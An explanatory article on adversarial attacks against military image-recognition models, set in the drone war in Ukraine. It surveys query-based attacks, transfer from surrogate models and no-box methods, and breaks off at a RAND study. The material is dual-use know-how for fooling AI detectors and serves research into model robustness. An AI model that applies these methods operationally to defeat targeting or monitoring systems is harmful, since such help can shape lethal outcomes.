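# Attacking fielded military AI models without queries or feedback

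## What an attacker cannot see in war

Armed forces use machine-learning models, both on board drones and at headquarters, to find vehicles, aircraft and people in camera images. An adversarial attack tries to make such a model err, for instance by covering a truck with a pattern that keeps a drone's software from recognising it. Researchers have studied these attacks for more than a decade, mostly in laboratories, where they can give the model an altered image and see its output. An army under drone attack can seldom test a disguise on the enemy's model beforehand, and often cannot tell afterwards whether the disguise had any effect.

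The "attacker" is the side that tries to fool the model, even when that side is under fire. The "owner" is the side that trains and fields the model, which is called the "target model". A truck crew hiding from a drone is therefore the attacker, and the army that launched the drone is the owner.

### Detectors and perturbations

A detector is a model that finds and labels objects in an image. For each video frame, it returns a list of rectangles, each with a label such as "tank" or "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The surrounding software ignores rectangles that score below a set threshold. All this can run on modest hardware. In a demonstration, not in combat, the Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems ran YOLOv8 Nano, a compact detector, on a drone carrying an Nvidia board that hobbyists can buy. *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, from Tom's Hardware,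 reports that the company claims 30 frames a second at a flying speed of about 20 metres a second. At those figures, the last 500 metres of an approach take 25 seconds and yield about 750 frames, so a truck's disguise has to keep working as the truck grows in the picture and the viewing angle changes.

In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman says the drone's computer compares camera images with examples uploaded earlier and steers toward the match. This describes the effect correctly but is imprecise about the mechanism, at least for a neural network. Training on the photographs sets millions of numerical weights, and the drone carries those weights rather than the photographs.

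A tracker follows one object from frame to frame after a person or a detector has picked it out, and it may be able to do this without classifying the object. So a pattern that makes a detector mistake a truck for a rock may do nothing against a drone whose pilot has already locked on to the truck.

A perturbation is a change to an object or image that causes a model to err. Chen's *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* traces the idea to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues at Google showed that noise too faint for people to notice could make a model misjudge an image. An attacker in war has no access to the drone's video, so the perturbation has to be on the object itself, as paint, texture or covering. Chen also mentions a 2019 project involving the US Army Research Laboratory, in which stickers on vehicles kept commonly used detectors, which anyone can run, from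 accurately identifying the vehicles in urban and forest settings. An attacker in war cannot run the enemy's detector.

How hard it is to find a good perturbation depends on what the attacker knows. The target model gives the truck in image $x$ a score $s(x)$, and the attacker wants a perturbation $\delta$ that pushes $s(x+\delta)$ below the threshold.

- A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can calculate how each small change to the pattern would raise or lower $s$.
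- A query-based attacker lacks the weights but can submit inputs to the target model and read the outputs, and so can improve $\delta$ by trial and error.
- A no-box attacker has neither the internals nor any query, and must choose $\delta$ without seeing a single value of $s$.

An army facing a drone that it has never captured is a no-box attacker.

### No queries before use, no feedback after it

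Without queries, an attacker cannot test designs on the target model. Given ten camouflage patterns, the attacker cannot measure which one lowers the model's score most, or whether any of them lowers it at all.

Without outcome feedback, meaning evidence after an attack of whether the target model erred, the attacker cannot fix a bad design or notice when a good one stops working. A good design can stop working because owners retrain their models. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recognition models need continuous updates from the battlefield to stay accurate as the enemy refines its evasion. A crew could keep trusting its camouflage paint for months after an update had made it useless.

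An attacker can have one of these two observations without the other. Someone who uploads an altered photograph to a social network cannot run the moderation software in advance, but soon learns whether the picture stayed up, and with enough uploads can use that feedback as a slow form of querying. An army that seizes a working drone can query the captured model freely and still not know whether last week's disguise fooled the drones that flew over it, which may have carried a newer version of the model.

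Feedback in war is also noisy, because drones miss for many reasons. If a drone flies past a painted truck, the paint is only one possible explanation. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes a CSIS estimate that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful engagements from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Even at the higher rate, 20–30 percent of engagements fail, and the estimate doesn't attribute those failures to disguises. Detectors also make mistakes when no one is trying to fool them. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* reports that trees can confuse the algorithms and that metallic glints from puddles sometimes pass for vehicles, so operators have to double-check automatic locks.

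### Where a model may sit in the targeting cycle

Militaries describe an attack as a cycle of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. For a fuel truck on a road behind the front, finding means noticing a possible target in hours of video, and a detector can scan the footage and flag candidates. Fixing means establishing what the object is and exactly where it is, and a model can supply the label. Sensors then track the truck as it moves. The "target" step is the decision, in which commanders weigh priorities, timing, rules of engagement and the danger to civilians, and software can help rank the options. Forces then engage the truck with a weapon. The final step is battle damage assessment, which estimates what the action did to the enemy, and models can help with the analysis.

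Chen goes through the same steps and finds a use for AI in nearly all of them, but sees no significant role for it in tracking. That judgement is now out of date, because onboard software on drones in Ukraine routinely tracks moving vehicles by keeping a lock on them. Chen's other point holds up better. A perturbation on the truck enters through the sensor, so it can reach every model that later processes the same imagery, including models the attacker doesn't know exist.

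Chen ran a wargame of an air raid on an airfield. Without perturbations, the raid succeeded in about 6 minutes and the raiding side lost no aircraft. With perturbations on the airfield's buildings, it failed after about 31 minutes and the raiding side lost four aircraft. Chen set the effect of the perturbations by hand, cutting the chance of full detection and identification from 1 to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9, so the wargame did not test whether a perturbation works. The result is evidence of how much a fooled model could matter to a battle, but it depends on an assumed reduction, and a real attacker would not know the actual one.

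### Onboard recognition in Ukraine, 2025 and 2026

Both armies in Ukraine now fly drones with AI models on board, and accounts differ on how much the software decides. In the usual arrangement, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy, a person finds and designates a target and software steers the drone for the final seconds, even if jamming has cut the radio link. Both sides use it routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The equipment is often a small add-on. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* explains that a module with a camera and a chip can let an ordinary first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by its video feed, recognise objects and lock on to them.

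Reporters for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* watched a pilot fly the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law. The pilot selected a moving car, waited for the sign of a lock and let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. Its neural network, which draws on hours of combat footage, recognises vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects, and the software takes over for the last 500 metres. The firm's test chief insists that humans select the target. In VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, a pilot locked another drone, the Bumblebee, on to a warehouse, and it hit the wall even though the link dropped during the dive. A second drone filmed the strike. Interceptors work similarly. In Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, says the operator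 picks an incoming drone with one click, and the interceptor recognises it and homes in as it gets close.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports that successful AI-guided strikes have risen tenfold since the start of 2026, but it gives no starting number, so the scale of the growth is unclear. The ministry also reports that Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision. Six of seven makers passed its tests, which required each drone to acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls in at least two of three attempts. The ministry maintains that a human still makes the decision to strike.

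That assurance fits the Lupynis well but is harder to reconcile with the Hornet, a US-made loitering munition (a drone that searches for a target and then crashes into it). Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reports that Ukraine used over 10,000 of them in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Both claims rest on one unnamed defence source. According to the reference work Rozouvan cites, the Hornet can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, similarly says in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, that Ukraine can launch hundreds toward a rough area and let AI direct them to Russian military targets "as they find them". Yet Russian analysts who examined wrecks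 found a radio control channel, though the drone does not need a permanent link, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Pět metrů nad zemí a dvousetkilometrová rychlost*. An operator may be approving targets over that channel on some flights and not on others, but none of these accounts establishes whether this happens.

The strongest claims of autonomy for Russian drones concern the V2U, which has been in combat since February 2025 according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. In *Lethal algorithms*, McAuliffe counts it as fully autonomous and notes that variants from late 2025 had no hardware for outside communication. But experts do not apply such labels consistently. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Russian drone strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 fully autonomous targeting, while McAuliffe calls it partially autonomous because people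 chose the area and software chose the final strike point.

Fedorov told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against targets in occupied Crimea, and that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. McAuliffe doubts that quadcopters reported near Bakhmut selected their own targets, because other reports describe them as following a pre-programmed plan. She also thinks drones with these AI functions, including those that need a human to lock the target, are a small percentage of the millions both sides have used, but cautions that there are no reliable numbers.

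Some military models also run outside the drone. Avengers, a Ukrainian system within the DELTA battlefield network, searches video for enemy equipment. In 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry said it detects about 70 percent of the equipment in the footage and takes 2.2 seconds per object. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* repeats these figures. The front produces more than 50,000 video streams a month, so such a system has a wide reach.

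### What an enemy could observe of each system

Suppose a Russian or Ukrainian unit has disguised a truck and wants to know whether the disguise fooled a model. How much the unit can learn depends on the kind of system that observed the truck.

| System | What the enemy sees of it | What a hit on the truck means | What a spared truck may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that picks its own target | The airframe and its flight path, perhaps with no radio signal | The model probably accepted the truck as a target | The model missed it, ranked something else higher, or never had it in view |
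| Drone with a human-chosen target and a software lock | The airframe, and a radio link until the final dive | A person chose the truck and the lock held | The pilot missed it or wanted another target, or the lock broke |
| Analysis of imagery far behind the front | At most a reconnaissance drone overhead | Someone found the truck, with or without the model's help | The model missed it, an analyst disagreed, or no weapon was available |

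The drone that picks its own target is the most informative of the three to an attacker, because no human judgement comes between the model's output and where the drone lands. But its owner may see almost as little as the enemy does. A drone without a radio link sends back no data, so unless another aircraft films the strike, the owner does not learn that the model was fooled either and has no prompt to retrain it.

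When a person chooses the target, what an attacker can infer depends largely on when the drone fails. If it dives at the truck and veers off in the last few hundred metres, that suggests a broken lock, though wind or a mechanical fault could look similar from the ground. If it never dives, the cause may have more to do with the pilot than with any model. The attacker may not even know whether a person chose the target. According to Hindustan Times, the two kinds of drone can share all their hardware, from the airframe to the onboard computer, and differ only in their software and in whether a person made the final decision.

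Models that analyze data behind the front reveal the least to the enemy. The enemy can recover a drone's computer when the drone crashes more or less intact, but it can't recover a model that runs on a distant server from battlefield wreckage. It sees the effect of that model's output only when an artillery shell or a drone arrives some time later, after people have handled the information. And if Avengers finds about 70 percent of equipment, it misses about 30 percent, so a truck's survival through a week of overflights is weak evidence that its paint fooled the model.

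### Four partial substitutes

An attacker who lacks both observations can still gather other evidence. It can build a surrogate, its own stand-in for the target model, and test whether a perturbation fools software of the same general type. Breaking Defense reports that Ukraine retrained publicly available models on combat data, so a Russian surrogate could start from the same public models, though not from the same footage. The attacker can also run field trials against its own cameras and detectors to find out whether a pattern still works when it is painted on and viewed from a distance, in different weather and in motion.

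A captured drone can show which model the enemy had loaded on it the day it fell, which classes of object that model covered and, if the memory is readable, its weights. Battle damage assessment, which the attacker here has to apply to its own losses, can help show whether disguised vehicles are hit less often than undisguised ones. Of the four sources, only this one provides evidence about the target model as the enemy is using it now, and the attacker has to separate the model's errors from all the other reasons a drone might miss.

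## What queries give an attacker in the laboratory

In the laboratory, an attacker can submit an image to the target model, read the output, alter the image and submit it again, rather than infer the model's errors from flight paths and wreckage. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) explains that a query returns the model's scores for the possible labels in the score-based setting, but only the winning label in the decision-based setting. Score-based attacks are generally stronger because almost any change to the image shifts the scores slightly, whereas the winning label changes only when another label overtakes it.

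*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) formally defines the score-based task. The attacker starts with an image that the model labels correctly, may change it only within a fixed limit, and has $n$ queries to make the model mislabel it. To guide the changes, the attacker uses the margin, which is the true label's score minus the highest score of any other label. The attack succeeds once the margin is negative. Most of this research concerns classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Against a detector, the attacker would try to lower the truck's score $s(x)$.

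### Estimating a gradient from scores

A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient, a list of slopes showing how much the score would rise or fall with a small change to each number in the image. An attacker who has scores but no weights can measure those slopes instead. It raises one value by a small amount $h$ and queries the model, lowers the same value by $h$ and queries again, then divides the difference between the two scores by the distance between the two images:

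$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{s(x + h e_i) - s(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value under test, and $e_i$ means that only this value changes. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) applied this finite-difference formula to a loss computed from a classifier's scores, with $h = 0.0001$. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about a fortieth of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can store. No ordinary camera would record so small a change, so the attacker has to feed numbers straight into the model.

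Estimating the gradient one value at a time is very slow. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, a common input size for detectors, has 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 values. With two queries per value, a single gradient takes 2,457,600 queries and is enough for only one small step. At the 30 frames a second that Scaleout claims for its drone, each gradient would take nearly 23 hours, and a hundred steps would take about 95 days.

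Chen and colleagues avoided most of this work. They updated 128 values at a time rather than waiting for a full gradient. They also searched for a coarse 32 by 32 pattern and enlarged it to fit the image, which left only 3,072 values to adjust. They stopped each attack after 1,500 rounds, or about 384,000 queries.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimated the gradient for the whole image at once instead of testing values one by one. Their method adds a faint random pattern to the image and queries the model, then subtracts the same pattern from the original and queries again. If adding the pattern raises the score, the gradient points partly along that pattern. Averaging many random patterns, each weighted by its effect on the score, gives a rough gradient, which is usually enough to improve the attack.

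A later method, *Square Attack* (2019), does not use the gradient at all. It adds vertical stripes to the image, then repeatedly picks a square at random, changes the colours inside it, and keeps the change if it helps the attack. Squares suit these networks, whose first layer applies small square filters, because a square of changed pixels completely fills more of those filters than a scattered or elongated shape of the same area.

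### Following the boundary with labels alone

An attacker without scores has to work at the boundary between images the model labels correctly and images it gets wrong, because small changes rarely flip a label elsewhere. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image of random noise that the model already gets wrong. The attack takes a random sideways step that keeps the same distance from the original photograph, and checks that the label is still wrong. If it is, the attack takes a small step toward the photograph and checks again. Gradually, the image comes to look like the original to a person, while the model continues to mislabel it.

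This wastes queries, because a rejected step teaches the attacker almost nothing. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made use of the rejections too. Their attack first finds the boundary by binary search, repeatedly halving the gap between a correctly labelled image and a mislabelled one. At that point $x$ it tries $B$ tiny moves in random directions $u_b$ and records only $\phi = +1$ if the label is wrong and $\phi = -1$ if it is right. The average

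$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + r u_b)\, u_b$$

with $r$ a very small radius, points away from the boundary into the region of wrong labels. The attack jumps in that direction, halving the jump until the label stays wrong, and then searches back toward the original. In effect it recovers a gradient direction from yes-or-no answers, starting with about 100 of them per round.

### How many queries real methods need

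The table gives results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 are widely used classifiers.

| Attack | Classifier | What a query returned | Aim | Queries per image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ZOO* | Inception-v3 | All scores | Any wrong label | Up to about 384,000 | 88.9% success |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Inception-v3 | All scores | One chosen wrong label | Median 11,550 | 99.2% success |
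| Ilyas and colleagues | Inception-v3 | Top label and its score | One chosen wrong label | Median 49,624 | 93.6% success |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Inception-v3 | Top label only | One chosen wrong label | Median 2.7 million | 90% success |
| *Square Attack* | Inception-v3 | All scores | Any wrong label | Median 24, mean 197 | 99.7% success |
| Brendel and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Top label only | Any wrong label | About 1.2 million | Change shrunk until no further progress |
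| *HopSkipJumpAttack* | ResNet-50 | Top label only | Any wrong label | 1,000 | About half the images fooled with no value changed by more than 16 levels out of 255 |

The three rows from Ilyas and colleagues are the best evidence of how much each kind of answer helps an attacker, because the classifier, the aim and the limit on the perturbation were the same in all three. The median number of queries rose about 230-fold when the attacker saw only the label instead of all the scores. The label-only attack had to build a substitute for the score by adding random noise to the image many times and measuring how often the classifier still returned the chosen label.

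Better algorithms have greatly reduced the number of queries an attack needs. Against the same classifier and with the same aim, *ZOO* had a budget of 384,000 queries, while *Square Attack* used a mean of 197, though the two measured the size of the perturbation differently. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), powerful score-based attacks now need dozens of queries and decision-based ones need thousands. Limiting the perturbation raises the number again. *STROKE* (2026), which covers only about 1 or 2 percent of the image, needs up to a few thousand queries for high success rates, even with scores. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), which makes its perturbations with an image generator, uses 360 or 720 queries per image. For attackers who see only labels, methods that estimate a direction at the decision boundary still typically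 need large query budgets, according to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026).

Some of those queries achieve something a truck crew doesn't need. The Boundary Attack uses most of its 1.2 million queries to make the change as small as possible, and Brendel and colleagues point out that it needs far fewer if the change only has to be imperceptible to people. A crew can even use paint or netting that anyone would notice. But the laboratory attacks tailor a perturbation to one fixed photograph and can usually alter any pixel, including the sky. A crew can change only the surface of its truck, and one design has to work in every frame from every angle.

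### Why the counts do not carry over to an enemy drone

Two dozen drone flights do not amount to the median of 24 queries, even for an army that comes under drone attack several times a day. *Adversarial Markov Games* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) reduces decision-based attacks to a common core, a test that returns +1 if the altered image fooled the model and −1 if it did not. The attacker can run this test "as long as the model responds", but an enemy drone sends the crew beneath it neither a score nor a label.

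In *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) say an attacker has query access only if it can query the model before sending its final input. They call the case without this access the most challenging, and give the example of someone who writes malware without being able to test it on the victim's scanner. A truck crew is in much the same position, except that the malware author can decide when to send the file.

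The crew doesn't choose when a drone comes, which model it carries or the angle of its approach. Each trial also costs the crew far more than an online query. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues found that one commercial image service charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that rate, the 2,457,600 queries of the naive example would cost about $5,900. Some online queries are riskier than others. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) studied services that screen out harmful content, where every image the filter catches may get the attacker's account suspended. They found that existing decision-based attacks trigger the filter very often. The attacks they designed cut the number of caught queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, in some cases by making many more queries overall.

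The Boundary Attack sets its step size so that the model mislabels about half of its sideways steps and labels the other half correctly. This ratio is efficient against a model on a server, but it would be ruinous for a truck crew on the road, because each correct label would mean that a drone had recognised the truck. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that existing decision-based attacks treat all queries as equally bad for the attacker.

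The model runs many times during one flight, about 750 in the earlier example of a 500-metre approach. But every run processes an image of the same paint, and the crew sees none of the scores and at best learns whether the drone hit.

Leaked scores would not make the finite-difference method work, because the formula assumes that only one value changes between two queries. Suppose that light, distance and angle shift the truck's score at random between flights, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that moving one value across its whole range would also shift the score by 0.01. With $h = 0.0001$, the random shifts cause an error of about 70 in the estimate of a slope of 0.01. Averaging reduces the error only with the square root of the number of repeats, so the crew would need about 50 million pairs of flights to bring the error down to the size of the slope. A larger $h$ greatly reduces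 the error, but even at 0.5, the largest possible, a single pair of flights has an error of 0.014, still larger than the slope. Brendel and colleagues noted a milder version of this problem in software, where randomness added inside a model is enough to severely impede a numerical estimate of the gradient. The owner may also retrain the model between flights, and the earlier measurements would then no longer describe the current model.

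Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that many papers in their own field assume unlimited queries, through a public interface or a local copy, and skip the reconnaissance a real intruder would have to do first. Their main example is a published attack on software that flags improper access to hospital records. A doctor or nurse carrying it out would first have to obtain access to the detection model, a suspicious request in itself, and then send it a large number of queries. An army has even less chance of getting that kind of access to the model in an enemy's drone.

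### Building a perturbation and checking a finished one

An attacker in the laboratory uses queries both to build a perturbation and to check whether the finished one fools the target model. During building, the answer to each query helps the attacker choose what to try next. Laboratory papers seldom need to separate these two uses. In the loop that *Dashed Line Defense* describes, the search runs until the margin turns negative, so the last query of the search also confirms that the perturbation works, and the attacker doesn't need an extra query to check it.

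One *Square Attack* result shows the difference between using queries to search and using them to confirm success. Against VGG-16, an older classifier, the median number of queries was 1. In at least half of the successful attacks, the starting stripes fooled the model before any search began, and the single query only confirmed it. An attacker with no queries could have added the same stripes and fooled just as many of those images, but would not have known which ones.

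Checking a design takes far fewer trials than searching for one. If a design works about half the time, 100 independent trials are enough to estimate its success rate to within about 10 percentage points, so comparing ten designs takes 1,000 trials. The trials can run in any order, and each needs to give only a yes or no. Conditions can also vary between trials. Changes in light and angle would ruin a finite-difference calculation, but they make the estimated success rate more realistic, provided that every design is tested under a similar mix of conditions.

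The substitutes available in war cover some of these jobs better than others. An attacker can use a surrogate for almost all of the work of building an attack, because the attacker has its weights and can calculate its gradient exactly, but success on the surrogate doesn't prove that the attack will work on the target model. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* reports a small demonstration over 100 samples in which an attack guided by a surrogate's gradient fooled the target model in only 29 percent of runs. Suya and colleagues describe hybrid attacks that narrow this gap but still need queries. Some start the search from a perturbation made on a surrogate, and others use the target model's outputs to improve the surrogate.

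An attacker can test a painted design in field trials, but only against their own detector. With a working captured drone, they can both build and test designs, but only for the model version it carried. Battlefield results give some evidence of whether a design works against the model in current use, but they arrive too slowly to guide a search in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

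## Surrogate models as stand-ins for the enemy's classifier

An army builds a surrogate by collecting pictures of the kinds of vehicle the enemy's model has to recognise and training its own model on them. A perturbation designed on the surrogate transfers if it also fools the enemy's model.

Miller and Vosoughi (2020) point out in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* that, because of transfer, an owner who keeps a model's weights private and blocks all queries is still exposed to anyone who can train a model on a compatible dataset. Researchers can easily meet that condition in the laboratory because they usually train the surrogate and the target on the same public dataset, but an army has to assemble its own.

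### Why a perturbation made on one model can fool another

Two networks trained separately end up with different weights, so it isn't obvious that they should err on the same image. A very simple classifier shows how they can. Suppose it multiplies each of the image's $n$ values by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score. If the attacker may shift each value by at most $\epsilon$, the biggest drop in the score comes from shifting every value against the sign of its weight. The attacker doesn't know these weights, but has a surrogate with weights $v_i$ and can use their signs instead. The target's score then falls by

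$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \,\mathrm{sign}(v_i)$$

If the target's weights are all the same size and the surrogate has the right sign for a share $p$ of them, this drop is $2p-1$ times what a white-box attacker would get. A surrogate that gets 60 percent of the signs right still achieves a fifth of the full effect. Random signs would have no effect on average, and on a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, their effect would typically be within about 2 percent of the full effect in either direction. So a mediocre copy of the target can be far better than none, because a slight advantage over chance on each value adds up over thousands of values.

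The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the same rule to a neural network. It calculates the gradient of the surrogate's loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, and changes every value in the image by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Many later attacks repeat this in smaller steps.

The signs tend to agree because both models learned to separate the same classes in similar pictures. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) derives the best attack on all linear classifiers at once, for a problem with two classes. The attack shifts every example of a class by the same amount, so that the averages of the two classes move toward each other. Linear classifiers depend mostly on those averages, so none can easily avoid the damage. The best attack on more flexible classifiers takes a different form, but in the paper's analysis it still depends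 much more on the images than on the details of any one target. If both armies retrain the same public model, their versions may also keep many of the same features, which helps the signs agree.

The surrogate and the target never agree completely, because each network has its own quirks. An attack that follows the surrogate's gradient too closely can produce a perturbation that exploits one of the surrogate's quirks, making its loss very high while barely changing the target's. Most methods for improving transfer are ways of keeping the attack from exploiting these quirks.

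### The no-box setting as a game

The name "no-box" comes from the paper that introduced *ZOO*, but Bose and colleagues formally defined the setting. The target model $f_t$ belongs to a set of possible models $\mathcal{F}$, called a hypothesis class. The attacker knows $\mathcal{F}$, has a reference dataset similar to the one the owner trained on, and can train a representative classifier $f_c$ from $\mathcal{F}$. The attacker knows nothing else about the target and cannot query it. The smaller $\mathcal{F}$ is, the more the attacker knows. $\mathcal{F}$ may contain a single model, in which case the attacker knows the target exactly, or every network of a broad type.

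Since the target could be any member of $\mathcal{F}$, the attacker should prepare for the one that is hardest to fool. Bose and colleagues express this as a game between a generator $g$, which produces perturbed images, and the representative classifier, which tries to label them correctly:

$$\max_{g}\ \min_{f_c \in \mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f_c(g(x,y,z)),\,y\big)\right]$$

The generator takes an image $x$, its true label $y$ and a random input $z$, and returns an altered image that differs from $x$ by at most $\epsilon$. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the classifier labels the altered image, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the images under attack. For any given generator, the inner minimum picks the classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ with the lowest average loss. The outer maximum picks the generator that makes this lowest loss as high as possible.

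If the attacker solves the game and the loss at the solution is $v$, every classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ has an average loss of at least $v$ on the perturbed images. This guarantee requires no queries, but it applies only if the enemy's model is in $\mathcal{F}$. Adding models to $\mathcal{F}$ can lower $v$ but never raise it, because one of the added models may be harder to fool. An attacker who knows less about the enemy's software has to include more models and so gets a weaker guarantee.

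The theory also needs assumptions that ordinary networks don't satisfy. Bose and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium, a point at which neither player gains by changing strategy alone, if the generator can produce any perturbation within the limit and $\mathcal{F}$ is convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two of its classifiers. The set of all possible classifiers is convex, and so is the set of linear classifiers built on fixed features, but the set of networks with one fixed architecture is not. Bose and colleagues call this last set "almost convex" and leave open whether training reaches the equilibrium, so the evidence that the method works for neural networks has to come from experiments.

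Training alternates between improving the generator and improving the classifier. It also uses a term that rewards the classifier for labelling ordinary images correctly, because the owner's model must do this as well. The most effective attacks depended on this term.

In the first test, the surrogate and the targets were trained on separate random portions of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker knew the targets' architecture and could change each pixel value by no more than about 8 levels out of 255. The generator fooled the targets on 87.0 percent of images, compared with 9.1 to 84.0 percent for four older transfer attacks. In a second test, the attacker had the training data but did not know the architecture. Perturbations made with VGG-16 as the surrogate produced error rates of 85.2 to 96.1 percent on four other architectures, compared with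 58.8 to 64.5 percent for the best of the older attacks.

### Ways to make a surrogate's perturbations transfer

Using several surrogates at once is the oldest remedy for quirks. The attacker looks for one perturbation $\delta$ that raises the average loss of $K$ different models:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell\big(f_k(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

A quirk of one model contributes only a $K$th of this average, while a weakness that all the models share contributes fully. The drawback, Miller and Vosoughi note, is that the attacker has to train several different classifiers and run them in parallel.

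An experiment by Suya and colleagues suggests how effective an ensemble of surrogates can be. They made perturbations on four surrogates and used *Square Attack*, the random-search method, only for the images on which those perturbations failed to transfer. Every attack still succeeded, and the average number of queries per image fell from 2,317 to 117, so most images must have needed few queries or none. A wartime attacker who could not query the enemy's classifier would have had only the perturbations made on the surrogates.

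Miller and Vosoughi tried a method that takes less computation, using a single surrogate and stopping its training early. A fully trained network fits its training images closely, which gives its loss many small local peaks where an attack can get stuck. A less-trained network has a simpler boundary between classes and fewer of these peaks. They trained a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10, saved a copy after each epoch (one pass through the training images), and used the copies to craft attacks on separately trained targets. The fully trained surrogate cut a second ResNet18's accuracy to 15.63 percent, while the best of the earlier copies cut it to 2.23 percent. Against GoogLeNet, a different architecture, the figures were 26.64 and 5.62 percent. In a preliminary test with two ResNet18 models, the copies that transferred best came from between epochs 20 and 40, whereas full training took 80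 to 89.

The gains were smaller and less regular on ImageNet. Early stopping made a DenseNet121 surrogate much more effective, cutting ResNet18's accuracy under attack to 5.31 percent, compared with 17.08 percent for the fully trained version. It hardly helped a MobileNetV2 surrogate, and made the attack slightly worse against three of the five targets, though one of those differences was only 0.14 points.

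Adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed images with their correct labels, is another way to improve a surrogate, and Suya and colleagues list it beside early stopping in their survey. The representative classifier in the game is in effect such a surrogate, since it keeps learning to label the generator's latest images correctly. Perturbations that fool only a fragile model soon stop working, and the generator has to find others. The high error rates that Bose and colleagues achieved across architectures fit this explanation, but their method also replaces the usual step-by-step attack with a trained generator, which may also have contributed.

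All these methods assume plenty of training images. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, asked what an attacker could do with 20 images from two classes. Ordinary training fails on so few, because the network memorises them and learns little that applies to other pictures. They used an auto-encoder instead, a network that compresses an image with an encoder and rebuilds a picture from the result with a decoder. They chose one image from each class as its prototype, $x^{(0)}$ or $x^{(1)}$, and trained the network to output the prototype of whichever class the input $x_i$ belonged to, by minimising

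$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left\lVert \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x_i)) - x^{(y_i)}\right\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the class of the input. The network can do this well only if it learns what distinguishes the two classes. The attack then alters an image so that the output moves away from its own prototype and toward the other one.

Li and colleagues tested the perturbations on eight ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers' average accuracy was 81.29 percent when the surrogate was an ordinary one trained on the 20 images, and 31.26 percent when it was the best version of the auto-encoder. A standard network trained on the full 1.2 million ImageNet images reduced accuracy less, to 36.26 percent. The team also attacked Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition service, using ten face images per surrogate, and its accuracy fell from 100 percent to 15.40 percent.

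This is the most encouraging result for an attacker with little data, but it would be hard to apply to a truck. The perturbation could change each pixel value by up to a tenth of its range, about 25 levels out of 255 and roughly three times the limit in the CIFAR-10 tests of the game. A crew painting a truck might accept changes that large. A bigger obstacle is that Li and colleagues trained a new surrogate for every image they attacked, with that image in the training set, which a crew can't do for frames that a drone has yet to record.

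### RAND's test of what the attacker knows

Real attackers usually know something about a target. They may have guessed its architecture or obtained some of its training images. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They completed the work in August 2021 at RAND, a US research organisation, for the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

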